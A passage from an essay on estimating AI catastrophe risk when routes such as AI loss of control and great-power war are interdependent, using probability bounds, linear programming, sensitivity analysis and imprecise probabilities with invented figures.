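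Ferson and colleagues give an example of three events with probabilities 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The chance that at least one happens is between 0.003 and 0.006. The chance that all three happen is between 0 and 0.001. If the events were independent, that chance would be six in a billion, but the true figure could be over 160,000 times higher, or zero.

An assessor who wrongly assumes independence in the invented AI example makes only a modest error about the chance that at least one route occurs, estimating 0.28 when the true value is between 0.20 and 0.30. But the same assumption could make the estimated chance of both routes five times too low. With the marginals fixed, positive dependence also makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, because the more often M and W coincide, the more often neither occurs.

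An engineering example from Ferson and colleagues uses both kinds of calculation. A pump fills a tank with compressed air. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and as a backup, a timer shuts down the system if the pump runs for 60 seconds without a break. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if the relay that powers the pump fails, or if the pressure switch and some part of the backup both fail. Per use, the probability is 5 in a million that the tank is defective, 30 in a million that the relay fails, and 100 in a million that the pressure switch fails. The failure probabilities of the backup parts add up to 160 in a million.

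If all these failures are independent, the switch and the backup fail together only about 16 times in a billion. That adds almost nothing to the risk from the other two faults, so the risk of a rupture is 35 in a million. Without any assumption about dependence, the switch and the backup could fail together as often as 100 times in a million, and the risk of a rupture could be anywhere from 30 to about 135 in a million. Nearly all of the possible increase comes from the switch and the backup, the only part of the system where two things must fail at once.

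A fire or a faulty batch of parts could produce that increase, and Ferson and colleagues note that such common causes often outweigh random hardware failures in practice. Reassuring arguments about AI often have the same form as this example. Someone who argues that a catastrophe would require three safeguards to fail, and multiplies three small probabilities, is using the calculation that unknown dependence can distort most.

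### How a total can exceed the sum

The upper bound on "at least one" is called *Boole's inequality*. For any events, the probability that at least one occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. This theorem may seem to rule out a total risk of catastrophe greater than the sum of the risks from each route, even though Bales's INTERACTION claim and the figures for smoking and asbestos both describe combinations whose effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects.

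To apply the inequality, we need to define one event for each route. Let the event for M be "a catastrophe occurs with M present" and the event for W be "a catastrophe occurs with W present". In the invented example no catastrophe happens without one of the routes, so the total risk is the probability of at least one of these events. Take the case where M and W are independent and the combination is very dangerous, with q = 0.02 and a chance of catastrophe r = 0.58 when both occur:

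P(catastrophe with M present) = 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.58 = 0.0156

P(catastrophe with W present) = 0.18 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.58 = 0.0170

The sum, 0.0326, is greater than the true total, 0.021, so the inequality holds. The difference of 0.0116 is the probability of a catastrophe with both routes present, which the sum includes twice.

These two figures are estimates for the world as it is, so the figure for M includes the cases where a war made an uncontrolled system deadlier. An assessor who studies each route in isolation gets 0.005 for M and 0.006 for W, which add up to only 0.011, about half the true total. This is consistent with Boole's inequality, which would limit the true total to 0.011 only if both figures described the world as it is. The 0.005 is instead what the probability of a catastrophe with M present would be if every case of M were only as dangerous as M is without a war.

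So the total can exceed the sum only if at least one of the estimates leaves out the influence of the other routes. Bales's wording is consistent with this, since Bales compares against what each harm would do in isolation.

Someone who adds up published risk figures therefore needs to know what each forecaster's figures describe. If they describe the world as it is, the sum equals the total risk, or exceeds it if some catastrophes involve several routes. If the forecasters assigned every catastrophe to a single cause, as is done on death certificates, the sum equals the total risk. If the figures describe each route in isolation, the sum could be too low or too high.

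For the world as it is, the estimate for one route also depends on the other routes. Similarly, the probability of dying from a particular cause varies with the other causes in the population and how they are related to it, according to University of Washington course slides on competing risks. In the case above, a treaty that ended all risk of war would lower the figure for M from 0.0156 to 0.005 without making AI systems themselves any safer.

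The net probabilities that medical statisticians use are also isolated estimates, but in Tsiatis's model they can't add up to less than the total. Each animal in the model has a potential survival time for each disease. It dies by a given age if at least one of those times is below that age, and removing one disease doesn't change the times for the others, so Boole's inequality applies. The model doesn't allow one disease to make another deadlier, the kind of effect that a positive interaction contrast between AI routes would require.

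Forecasters can also treat a route in isolation both when they judge how often it occurs and when they judge how dangerous it is. In the case where conflict makes loss of control more likely (q = 0.05 and r = 0.28), the peacetime probability of M is about 0.06, and the probability of W when no misaligned system is loose is about 0.17. Multiplying each probability by the danger of that route alone and adding the results gives about 0.008, while the true total is 0.021.

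### The range of the total risk

In the invented example, the total risk is 0.011 + q × (r − 0.08). Given the marginals, q must be between 0 and 0.10, while r can be anything from 0 to 1, so the total can be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.103. The sum of the isolated estimates, 0.011, is near the bottom of this range.

Both extremes occur when q is 0.10, which means that a misaligned system gets out of control only during a conflict. At the maximum, every such case ends in catastrophe, which contributes 0.10, and conflicts without a misaligned system contribute another 0.003. At the minimum, the conflict and the system somehow neutralise each other, so only the 0.003 remains.

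Adding assumptions one at a time shows how much each of them contributes to a precise answer:

| What the assessor assumes (invented example) | q | r | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the marginals and the danger of each route alone | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 1 | 0.003 to 0.103 |
| Also that r is 0.58 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.011 to 0.061 |
| Also that M and W are independent, with r unknown | 0.02 | 0 to 1 | 0.009 to 0.029 |
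| Both independence and r = 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.021 |

Assuming independence removes about four fifths of the original range by excluding the cases where M and W often coincide, which is where r matters most.

### Ranges for the marginals

So far the marginal probabilities have been exact, but few people would claim to know the probability of losing control of an AI system to two decimal places. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assessor puts the probability of M between 0.05 and 0.15 and that of W between 0.10 and 0.30. The Fréchet bounds still apply, using the highest marginals for the upper bounds and the lowest for the lower bounds. So q lies between 0 and 0.15, and the probability of at least one route lies between 0.10 and 0.45.

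The highest marginals give the maximum total risk, about 0.155, but raising a marginal can also lower the minimum. If M has a probability of 0.05 and W 0.10, M occurs only during conflicts, and r is 0, then conflicts without M leave a total risk of 0.0015. If M's probability is also 0.10, M and W can always occur together, so that neither occurs alone and the total risk is 0. To be sure of finding the true extremes, the assessor has to search every combination of values that the ranges allow.

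### Hailperin's linear program

Hailperin introduced a general method for that search in 1965. His method, as *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) explains, assigns an unknown probability to each region of a Venn diagram. Two events produce four regions, the cells of the table above, and n events produce 2^n. The assessor writes everything they know as equations or inequalities that only add the unknowns together or multiply them by constants. Finding the largest or smallest value of some sum of the unknowns under these conditions is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve.

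For a small example, add a third invented event, D, a long failure of the power grid, with a probability of 0.08. Suppose the assessor also believes that M and W coincide with probability 0.05, and M and D with probability 0.07. Write xM for the probability that M occurs without the others, xMW for M and W without D, and so on, with x0 for none of the three. All eight unknowns must be at least 0, and they must satisfy

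x0 + xM + xW + xD + xMW + xMD + xWD + xMWD = 1

xM + xMW + xMD + xMWD = 0.10 (M)

xW + xMW + xWD + xMWD = 0.20 (W)

xD + xMD + xWD + xMWD = 0.08 (D)

xMW + xMWD = 0.05 (M and W)

xMD + xMWD = 0.07 (M and D)

To bound the chance that all three events occur, the assessor finds the smallest and largest possible xMWD. This program is simple enough to solve by hand. The last two equations give xMW = 0.05 − xMWD and xMD = 0.07 − xMWD. Substituting these into the equation for M leaves

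xM = xMWD − 0.02

The three events must occur together with probability at least 0.02, because xM can't be negative, and at most 0.05, because xMW can't be negative. The lower limit follows from the probabilities involving M. M and W occur together with probability 0.05, and M and D with probability 0.07. These add up to 0.12, but M has a probability of only 0.10, so the two must overlap by at least 0.02.

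For "at least one", the assessor instead finds the smallest and largest values of 1 − x0. W occurs without M with probability 0.15, and D occurs without M with probability 0.01, so these cases can overlap by at most 0.01. The chance of at least one event is therefore between 0.25 and 0.26. The three marginals alone would have allowed anything from 0.20 to 0.38 for at least one event, and from 0 to 0.08 for all three. Adding the two pairwise probabilities nearly fixes the chance of at least one event, but the upper bound on the chance of all three is still 2.5 times the lower bound.

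The program can also detect contradictions. If the same assessor put the chance of all three events at 0.01, no set of non-negative probabilities would satisfy the equations, and the assessor would have to change at least one judgment. Such conflicts are easy to miss when an assessor answers questions about single events, pairs and triples separately.

To use a range instead of a single probability, the assessor replaces "= 0.10" in the equation for M with the condition that the sum lies between 0.05 and 0.15. Ferson and colleagues report Hailperin's proof that this method yields the best possible bounds for any combination of events built from "and", "or" and "not". By adding catastrophe as another event, the assessor can leave r unknown and obtain the range from 0 to 0.155 given above. *Probability bounds of logical expressions* documents free software for the calculation.

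The number of unknowns doubles with every added event. Ten routes need 1,024, which an ordinary computer handles easily, but thirty would need over a billion. Kaski and colleagues prove that finding the exact bounds on "at least one" is NP-hard, even when the inputs cover only single events and pairs and are known to be consistent. A fast general method is therefore unlikely to exist, since it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Ferson and colleagues note that an analyst who accepts valid but looser bounds needs only about four calculations per input. For most lists of AI routes, the size of the program is a minor obstacle compared with the shortage of credible figures for the pairs.

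### How wide the bounds become

Banks and insurers have the same difficulty with financial losses. Bernard and Vanduffel (2015), in *A New Approach to Assessing Model Risk in High Dimensions*, observe that a firm often knows how each of its risks behaves but has little information about how they depend on one another. One of their examples has 20 risks, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the total, which measures how much the firm's overall result varies, is 4.47 if the risks are independent. If nothing is known about dependence, it could be anywhere from 0, where gains and losses always cancel, to 20, where all the risks rise and fall together.

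Bernard and Vanduffel then suppose that the firm's model of the dependence is right except in extreme conditions, when at least one risk is in the top or bottom 0.05% of its range. These conditions make up only about 2% of cases, but the standard deviation could still be anywhere from 4.40 to 5.65, so a firm that relied on the independent model could underestimate it by a quarter. If the model fails in 18% of cases, the upper limit rises to 10.6.

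Loans show the problem more starkly, because a default, like a catastrophe, either happens or doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has made 10,000 loans of equal size, each with a 2% chance of default within the year. On average 200 borrowers will default, however the defaults depend on one another. The bank wants to be able to survive all but the worst 1% of years. If the borrowers are independent, it must be able to withstand about 233 defaults. But the 2% chances are also consistent with all 10,000 borrowers defaulting together in 2% of years and none defaulting in the rest, in which case it must withstand 10,000. They are also consistent with all the borrowers defaulting in exactly 1% of years and about 101 defaulting in every other year, in which case it must withstand only about 101. So even if the bank knows each loan's chance of default exactly, the number of defaults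 it must withstand could be anywhere from about 101 to 10,000.

Researchers who work with more realistic portfolios reach a similar conclusion. *How robust is the value-at-risk of credit risk portfolios?* (2015) describes the gap between the worst and best cases as typically very high, and attributes it to not using any information about dependence. In *Measuring Portfolio Risk Under Partial Dependence Information*, Bernard, Denuit and Vanduffel (2018) write that bounds of this kind are "often too wide to be useful in practice". A government may likewise find it hard to act on an estimate that puts the risk of catastrophe between 0.003 and 0.103.

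Ferson and colleagues reply by citing Williamson's 1989 remark that loose bounds are no argument against the method, since they reveal "the danger, even in simple problems, of assuming independence" to get a single answer. If the bounds are as tight as the inputs allow, anyone who wants a narrower range needs evidence for it. In an earlier paper, *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya similarly criticize analysts who fill gaps in their data with standard distributions, a habit they consider closer to wishful thinking than to scientific deduction.

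The reply is right that the precision comes from assumptions. In the invented example, someone who reports a total risk of 0.021 has assumed both that M and W are independent and that r is 0.58, and the evidence used to estimate the marginals supports neither. Reporting the wide range makes those assumptions visible. But the range also includes possibilities that hardly anyone believes, such as a war that makes a misaligned system harmless. An assessor who has good reason to exclude these possibilities but leaves them in ignores what they know, and Ferson and colleagues recommend making no assumption about dependence only where the analyst cannot justify one.

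Credit researchers have looked for such justified assumptions. *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (2024) derives bounds for borrowers whose defaults all become more likely as a common risk factor rises. *How robust is the value-at-risk of credit risk portfolios?* shows that information about the variance and skewness of the total loss narrows the bounds considerably. But estimates for very rare losses, which regulators care about most, remain highly uncertain, even though banks have records of many defaults.

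## Sensitivity analysis and the assumptions that narrow the range

An assessor who cannot act on a range of 0.003 to 0.103 can narrow it by adding assumptions. The econometrician Charles Manski developed a transparent method for doing this, called *partial identification*. The analyst starts with the range that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions one at a time, weakest first, and reports the new range after each. Manski bases this order on his "law of decreasing credibility", which holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger.

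Suppose a pollster asks 100 people about a new law. Eighty answer, 48 of them in favour, and 20 refuse. Between 48 and 68 of the 100 support the law, depending on what the 20 think. If we assume that the refusers are no more likely to support it than the people who answered, at most 12 of them do, and the range shrinks to between 48 and 60. If we assume that they are equally likely to support it, the estimate is 60. A reader who rejects the last assumption can still use the range of 48 to 60, but only if the report gives it as well as the single figure.

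### Four assumptions about the invented example

Independence and a value of 0.58 for r are strong assumptions, because each replaces a whole range with a single number. An assessor can instead make assumptions that only exclude part of a range:

| Assumption added (invented example) | q | r | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the marginals and the danger of each route alone | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 1 | 0.003 to 0.103 |
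| M and W coincide at least as often as they would if independent | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0 to 1 | 0.003 to 0.103 |
| The interaction contrast is not negative | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.08 to 1 | 0.011 to 0.103 |
| A conflict occurs in at most half of the cases of M | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 1 | 0.011 to 0.057 |
| r is at most 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.5 | 0.011 to 0.032 |

Each limit comes from putting the most extreme remaining values into the formula for the total, 0.011 + q × (r − 0.08). In the last row, for example, the highest total is 0.011 + 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.032.

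The first assumption, non-negative dependence, removes a fifth of the range for q but doesn't narrow the range for the total, because it still allows q = 0.10, where both extremes occur. It has no effect in the last row either, because the lowest total there occurs when the contrast is zero, which makes q irrelevant. The assumption is useful only if there is reason to put r well above 0.08. If r were at least 0.30, for instance, the assumption would raise the lower limit from 0.011 to about 0.015.

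How much a cap contributes depends on when the assessor applies it. In the table, the cap on q lowers the upper limit by 0.046, and the cap on r then lowers it by another 0.025. If the cap on r comes first, it lowers the limit by 0.050, and the cap on q then lowers it by another 0.021. One way to divide the total reduction between the caps is to average each cap's contribution over every possible order, which gives its *Shapley value*. Here the values are about 0.034 for the cap on q and 0.038 for the cap on r.

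### Who would accept the assumptions

The usual argument for non-negative dependence is that the same conditions favour several risks at once. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of threats to humanity's long-term future, expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes by a group of critics, quotes this and asks whether the expectation is justified. Few people defend independence as a description of real disasters. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) extend a 1980 theorem about the spread of deaths because it assumed independent risks, which they think limits its relevance to real catastrophes.

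But if the risks aren't independent, each could make the other more or less likely. Governments that expect a war might guard their most capable systems more closely, which would make M less likely in wartime. A system that escaped control early might also leave no state able to start a war.

Bales's argument about exhausted institutions supports a non-negative contrast. Bales also gives the main reason to doubt it, which is that one frightening accident could prompt rules that limit later harm. Even routes that cause catastrophe independently have a slightly negative contrast (−0.0015 in the example), but allowing for this would lower the bottom of the range by less than 0.0002.

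The cap on q means a conflict is at most 2.5 times as likely when a misaligned system is loose as it is overall (0.5 against 0.20). Someone who thinks control could easily fail in peacetime, through a careless test or a theft, might find this cap generous. Someone who thinks companies and armies would release unsafe systems mainly under wartime pressure would reject it, because on that view most cases of M happen during a conflict.

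The cap on r has the least evidence behind it, since nobody has observed M and W together. An assessor might defend the cap by arguing that operators would often regain control, or that wars usually end before they destroy everything. Someone who expects a superintelligent system to defeat all resistance would disagree, but should also object to the figure of 0.05 for M alone. The cap is harder to defend against someone who accepts that each route is fairly harmless alone but expects the combination to be fatal, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, because that view is consistent with the example's other figures.

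### A model with a shared cause

Instead of assuming limits on q, the assessor can model why M and W might coincide. Suppose that developers may enter an intense race to build more capable AI, with probability 0.5. The race leads companies to skip safety tests and makes rival states more suspicious of each other. As before, the figures are invented:

| | Probability of M | Probability of W |
|---|---|---|
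| With a race | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Without a race | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The averages match the marginals in the example. Suppose also that the race is the only link between the two routes, so that M and W are independent once we know whether there is a race. Then

q = 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

Under full independence q would be 0.02, so the race adds 0.008. If c is the probability of the shared cause, the addition is always

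c × (1 − c) × (change in P(M)) × (change in P(W))

which here is 0.25 × 0.16 × 0.20. If the race changed the probability of only one route, the addition would be zero, however large that change was.

A race makes M nine times as likely and W three times as likely, yet the probability of a conflict given M rises only from 0.20 to 0.28. The marginal probabilities of M and W limit how much dependence a shared cause can create. With a race probability of 0.5, dependence is strongest when M and W occur only during races, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.40, which gives q = 0.04. For this mechanism alone to raise q to 0.05, the shared cause would need a probability of 0.4 or less. Rare conditions that greatly raise both risks can therefore produce stronger dependence than frequent ones.

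In the model, 0.027 of the 0.028 probability that M and W coincide comes from worlds with a race, so r almost entirely reflects the danger of the combination during a race. The assessor should therefore estimate r by picturing developers who are racing, rather than calm, cooperative developers facing a loose system and a distant war.

The model gives a total between about 0.009 and 0.037 if r can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and between 0.011 and 0.023 if r is between 0.08 and 0.5. This second range is narrower than the last row of the earlier table because the model assumes that the race is the only link. Anyone who thinks that war itself leads people to deploy misaligned systems would reject that assumption. If such direct links only make the two routes coincide more often, 0.028 becomes a lower limit on q, replacing the 0.02 that follows from non-negative dependence.

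### Ord's check

A quicker test, which needs no causal model, is to vary the assumed correlation between risks. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord advises readers to assume first that risks are independent, and then to see how the results change if they are fully correlated or fully anticorrelated.

Ord's book is about existential catastrophes, which permanently destroy humanity's potential. Their total risk is the probability that at least one occurs, and positive correlation lowers it. For example, two catastrophes with invented probabilities of 0.10 and 0.03 give a total of 0.127 if they are independent, 0.10 if the less likely one occurs only together with the more likely one, and 0.13 if they never occur together.

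The assumed correlation barely changes the total, but it does change the priorities. Under full correlation, preventing the rarer catastrophe does not reduce the total, because the other one happens anyway. Under anticorrelation, preventing it reduces the total by the full 0.03. *A critique of The Precipice*, by the same group of critics, makes the general point that high correlation gives the more probable risks a disproportionate share of the total.

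M and W are different because neither is a catastrophe in itself. With r at 0.58, the check gives a total of 0.021 under independence, 0.061 under full correlation and 0.011 under full anticorrelation. Correlation raises the total here but lowered it for Ord's catastrophes, so an assessor has to know which kind of event a probability refers to before predicting the direction of the effect. The check also holds r fixed. If r were 0.08, all three cases would give 0.011, and a reader might conclude that interaction doesn't matter even though the check varied only one of its two unknowns.

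Ord makes another estimate that doesn't split the interaction into q and r. He estimates that roughly a tenth of existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other. Since he puts the whole risk at about one in six, great-power war accounts for about one in sixty, or 0.017. That figure combines the chance of war, its direct danger and all its effects on the other risks.

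People may find a question like this easier to answer than one about a conditional probability they have never considered. The answer is still a judgment, and *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* lists it among claims that the chapter supports poorly or not at all.

### Changing one input at a time

When analysts can't check a model against outcomes, they can still find out which inputs most affect its results. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend such sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute for validation. They suggest that errors in a parameter may matter less if varying it widely hardly changes the final figure.

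The simplest version is a *one-at-a-time sweep*. The analyst chooses a baseline, moves one input across its range while holding the others fixed, then returns it to the baseline and moves the next. Suppose the assessor in the invented example starts from no dependence and no interaction, so that q is 0.02 and r is 0.08. Raising q to 0.05 leaves the total at 0.011. Raising r to 0.5 instead brings the total to about 0.019. The assessor might conclude from these results that q does not matter and that the total cannot go much above 0.019.

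Raising both inputs together gives 0.032. The sweep doesn't include that combination, so it misses more than half of the possible increase. The same problem occurs in any model that multiplies two uncertain quantities. When one is at or near zero in the baseline, the other appears not to matter.

So q would pass the test that Jackson and colleagues suggest, even though the same change in q raises the total by two thirds when r = 0.5. They are cautious in their wording and present these methods as checks on internal consistency, which cannot show whether a model describes the real world. A sweep is still useful if the analyst repeats it from several baselines, including some where the suspected interaction is large.

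### Changing everything together

*Global sensitivity analysis* varies all the inputs at once. In its variance-based form, the analyst gives each input a probability distribution, calculates the total for many random combinations, and divides the variance of the results among the inputs. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) If q and r vary independently of each other, the variance of the total in the invented example has three parts:

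(mean of q)² × variance of IC, the part due to r alone

(mean of IC)² × variance of q, the part due to q alone

variance of q × variance of IC, the part due to the two together

If q is equally likely to take any value from 0.02 to 0.05, and r any value from 0.08 to 0.5, then r alone accounts for 80% of the variance, q alone for 15%, and their joint effect for 5%. Learning r exactly would therefore remove 80% of the variance on average, so an assessor who can fund only one research project should apparently fund one on r.

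These percentages depend heavily on the ranges. With the widest ranges that the marginals allow, 0 to 0.10 for q and 0 to 1 for r, the share for r alone falls to 49% and the share for q alone rises to 35%. If the assessor felt sure that r was between 0.3 and 0.5 but knew nothing more about q, the share for q alone would be 88%. A confident guess about r would therefore shift research to q, even if the guess was wrong.

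Jackson and colleagues propose using Shapley values, among other tools, to check whether the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. This check would expose the reversal just described. However, agreement among the experts would be weaker evidence than it seems if they had all read the same papers and so shared the same confidence about r.

The method also needs a distribution for each input, and the catastrophe record provides none for q or r. Treating all values in a range as equally likely is a choice, which analysts can avoid by working with a set of distributions. An input that accounts for a large share of the variance may still be unable to change a decision, because it can move the total a great deal without bringing it near the level at which anyone would act differently.

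### Breakdown values

A *breakdown value* is the smallest interaction that would change a stated conclusion or decision. The assessor begins with the decision and works backwards to the interaction. Suppose a government will pay for an expensive safety programme only if the total risk is at least 0.03. The separate routes contribute 0.011, so the interaction has to supply the rest:

q × IC ≥ 0.019

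For any value of q, dividing 0.019 by q gives the smallest sufficient contrast, and adding 0.08 gives the smallest sufficient r:

| Dependence assumed (invented example) | q | Breakdown value of IC | Smallest sufficient r |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and W are independent | 0.02 | 0.95 | None (1.03 is impossible) |
| A race is the only link | 0.028 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Conflict occurs in half of the cases of M | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
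| M occurs only during conflicts | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

If the routes are independent, the government can decline the programme without knowing r, because even with r at 1 the total is 0.0294, just under the threshold. But the margin is so small that if q were 0.021 instead of 0.02, or P(M) were 0.103 instead of 0.10, a high enough r would push the total over the threshold. Few people who estimate P(M) at 0.10 could rule out 0.103.

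Breakdown values also help to judge the four assumptions made earlier. Together, those assumptions gave a total between 0.011 and 0.032. This range includes the threshold of 0.03, so they do not quite settle the decision. The total reaches the threshold only if q is above about 0.045 and r is at least 0.46, which is a small part of what the assumptions allow. The assessor had no data for choosing a cap of 0.5 on r over one of 0.45, but with the lower cap the highest total would have been 0.0295 and the case for the programme would have failed.

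The main advantage of starting from the decision is that people who disagree about r need only agree on which side of the breakdown value it falls. If one expert puts r at 0.1 and another at 0.4, and both accept that q is at most 0.05, they can both oppose the programme. If their estimates are 0.4 and 0.5, they know they have to settle which side of the breakdown value r falls on. But the method only shows how large the interaction must be to change the decision, and someone still has to judge whether an interaction of that size is plausible.

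### When the assumptions may be wrong

Every narrowed range holds only if the assumptions behind it are true. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem for reports that put a catastrophe's probability very low. Such a report really gives the probability of the catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

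P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

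Ord and colleagues show that a flaw rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and a study that found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

They add that the correction matters most when the reported risk is tiny, since a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%. A total of 0.03 is not tiny, but the correction still matters here because the four assumptions are far less secure than a published calculation in physics. Suppose the assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that all four are true. If they are, the total is between 0.011 and 0.032. If any is false, it could be anywhere in the original range of 0.003 to 0.103. Weighting the limits of these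 two ranges by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a total between about 0.009 and 0.046.

The same calculation gives a breakdown value for confidence. The assessor who capped r at 0.45 found a highest possible total of 0.0295, and would have to be at least 99.3% sure that all the assumptions hold to keep the weighted upper limit below 0.03. This standard is strict because it assumes the worst case whenever any assumption fails. Still, anyone who describes the total as safely below the threshold is relying on this degree of confidence or on a further argument that the worst case is unlikely.

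### Whether to model dependence at all

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, which they say "is rarely justified". In their cyberattack example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so an expert who has underestimated one ability has probably underestimated the other.

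Treating the steps of an attack as independent can make its estimated probability far too low, as a hypothetical five-step attack shows. Suppose each step succeeds with probability 0.1 if AI systems are weak and 0.9 if they are strong, and that weak and strong are equally likely. A model that treats the steps as independent gives each an average probability of 0.5 and the whole attack a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. But the same systems carry out every step. If they are strong, the attack succeeds with probability 0.59, and if they are weak, it almost never does. The average is about 0.30, nearly ten times the independent model's estimate.

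Jackson and colleagues see a good reason to keep models simple, because the number of parameter pairs that might be correlated grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. They warn that a model of the dependence might sometimes need new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modeling it.

Assessors can limit the growth in the number of estimates by assuming that only a shared cause links the routes to catastrophe. For ten routes whose individual probabilities are known, they then need 11 more figures (the probability of the cause and its effect on each route) instead of a joint probability for each of the 45 pairs.

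Even so, the warning applies to the race model. The model replaces the single unknown q with five figures, and the two marginals fix only two of them. If the assessor has no firm view of the rest and would accept any race probability from 0.2 to 0.8, q can be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10. Non-negative dependence gave the same range without any model. The race model explains how the routes could coincide, but it doesn't narrow q without evidence about races.

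The breakdown method gives a different answer about the decision. With r between 0.08 and 0.5, the total is between 0.011 and 0.019 under an independent model, and between 0.011 and 0.032 under one that lets q rise to 0.05. The independent model's narrower range is not a reason to prefer it, because it comes from fixing q at 0.02, the one value in the breakdown table for which no r could justify the programme. Leaving out the uncertainty about q, which exists whether or not it is modelled, settles the government's decision by assumption. To include it, the assessor needs no new parameters and only has to judge whether q × IC could reach 0.019.

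The simple model is enough for other decisions. If the threshold were 0.05, the total would stay below it for every q and r that the four assumptions allow, so the assessor could stop there. Comparisons between policies can be even more robust. Preventing every conflict would leave a total of 0.005, from M alone, and preventing every loss of control would leave 0.006, from W alone. Preventing conflict therefore helps slightly more, whatever q and r are, as long as preventing one route doesn't change how often the other occurs. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage and still produce the same ranking of interventions. They suggest that rough estimates may be adequate for choosing between mitigations, while risk thresholds may require cautious upper limits.

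Independence also becomes harder to defend as the number of pairs grows. Suppose the separate risks from ten routes still add up to 0.011 and only pairs interact. For the total risk to reach 0.03, the 45 pairs must contribute 0.019, an average of about 0.0004 each. A pair that coincides with probability 0.005 and has a contrast of 0.084 contributes that much. An assessor could reasonably dismiss each interaction as too small to matter and still underestimate the total.

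## Imprecise probabilities and the case for a single prior

An assessor who has narrowed the total risk to between 0.011 and 0.032 must still decide whether to weight the values in that range. A Bayesian weights them by probability and can then report an average. An assessor who uses *imprecise probabilities* leaves them unweighted and reasons with the whole range. The choice matters most for quantities like the interaction term, where no amount of data will correct a bad weighting.

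### Sets of distributions

An imprecise probability is a set of probability distributions. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. In the invented example, each value of q from 0 to 0.10 belongs to a different distribution. All of them give M a probability of 0.10, so its lower and upper probabilities are both 0.10. The event that M and W both occur has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.10.

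The statistician Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory, interpreted these numbers as betting prices. For a ticket that pays $100 if M and W both occur, the lower probability gives the highest price at which the assessor would buy, here $0, and the upper probability gives the lowest price at which she would sell, here $10. At any price in between, she may do neither. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999) write in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* that a decision maker need not choose between every pair of alternatives and can suspend judgement.

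Having a set of distributions is different from having a probability distribution over the possible values of q, because a set has no weights with which to take an average. If the assessor thinks every value from 0 to 0.10 is equally likely, the probability that both routes occur is the average, 0.05, and she should buy the ticket at any price below $5 and sell it at any price above. Someone who knew that q was 0.05 would trade at the same prices. The assessor's uncertainty about q affects how fast she changes her mind when she gets evidence about it, but doesn't affect this bet.

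### Walley's model for a record without events

Walley's best-known model starts with a problem that Jean-Marc Bernard (2006) describes in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. Someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red marbles from a bag with unknown contents, and the task is to find the probability that a later draw will be red.

A common Bayesian method treats prior opinion as a number of imaginary earlier draws. Let s be that number and t the fraction of them that were red. After n real draws, of which k were red, the probability of red is

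(k + s × t) / (n + s)

The difficulty is choosing t. Someone who sorts marbles into "red" and "not red" and treats the two alike gives red a starting probability of 1/2, while someone who lists red, blue and green gives it 1/3. Walley's paper *Inferences from Multinomial Data* proposes the principle that conclusions should not depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Walley therefore fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1, so the probability of red runs from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). Before any draws, the range is 0 to 1. After the six draws, it is 0.125 to 0.375 if s is 2, and 0.143 to 0.286 if s is 1, as the software guide *Imprecise Dirichlet Model* shows.

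With only two outcomes, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe, this is the *imprecise beta model*. In a record of n years without a catastrophe, k is 0, and the probability of a catastrophe in the next year runs from

0 to s/(n + s)

Ten clear years with s = 2 give 0 to 2/12, or about 0.17. A hundred give 0 to about 0.02. A Bayesian who began with a flat prior, treating every annual risk from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would say 1/12 after ten years, which is the case s = 2 and t = 1/2. (The limit of 26% for the same record is not a rival to 0.17, because it is a confidence limit on the annual risk and not a probability for next year.)

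The range shrinks to half its original width after s years without a catastrophe, so a cautious analyst chooses a larger s. The data do not determine s. With s = 1, the upper end after ten such years would be 0.09.

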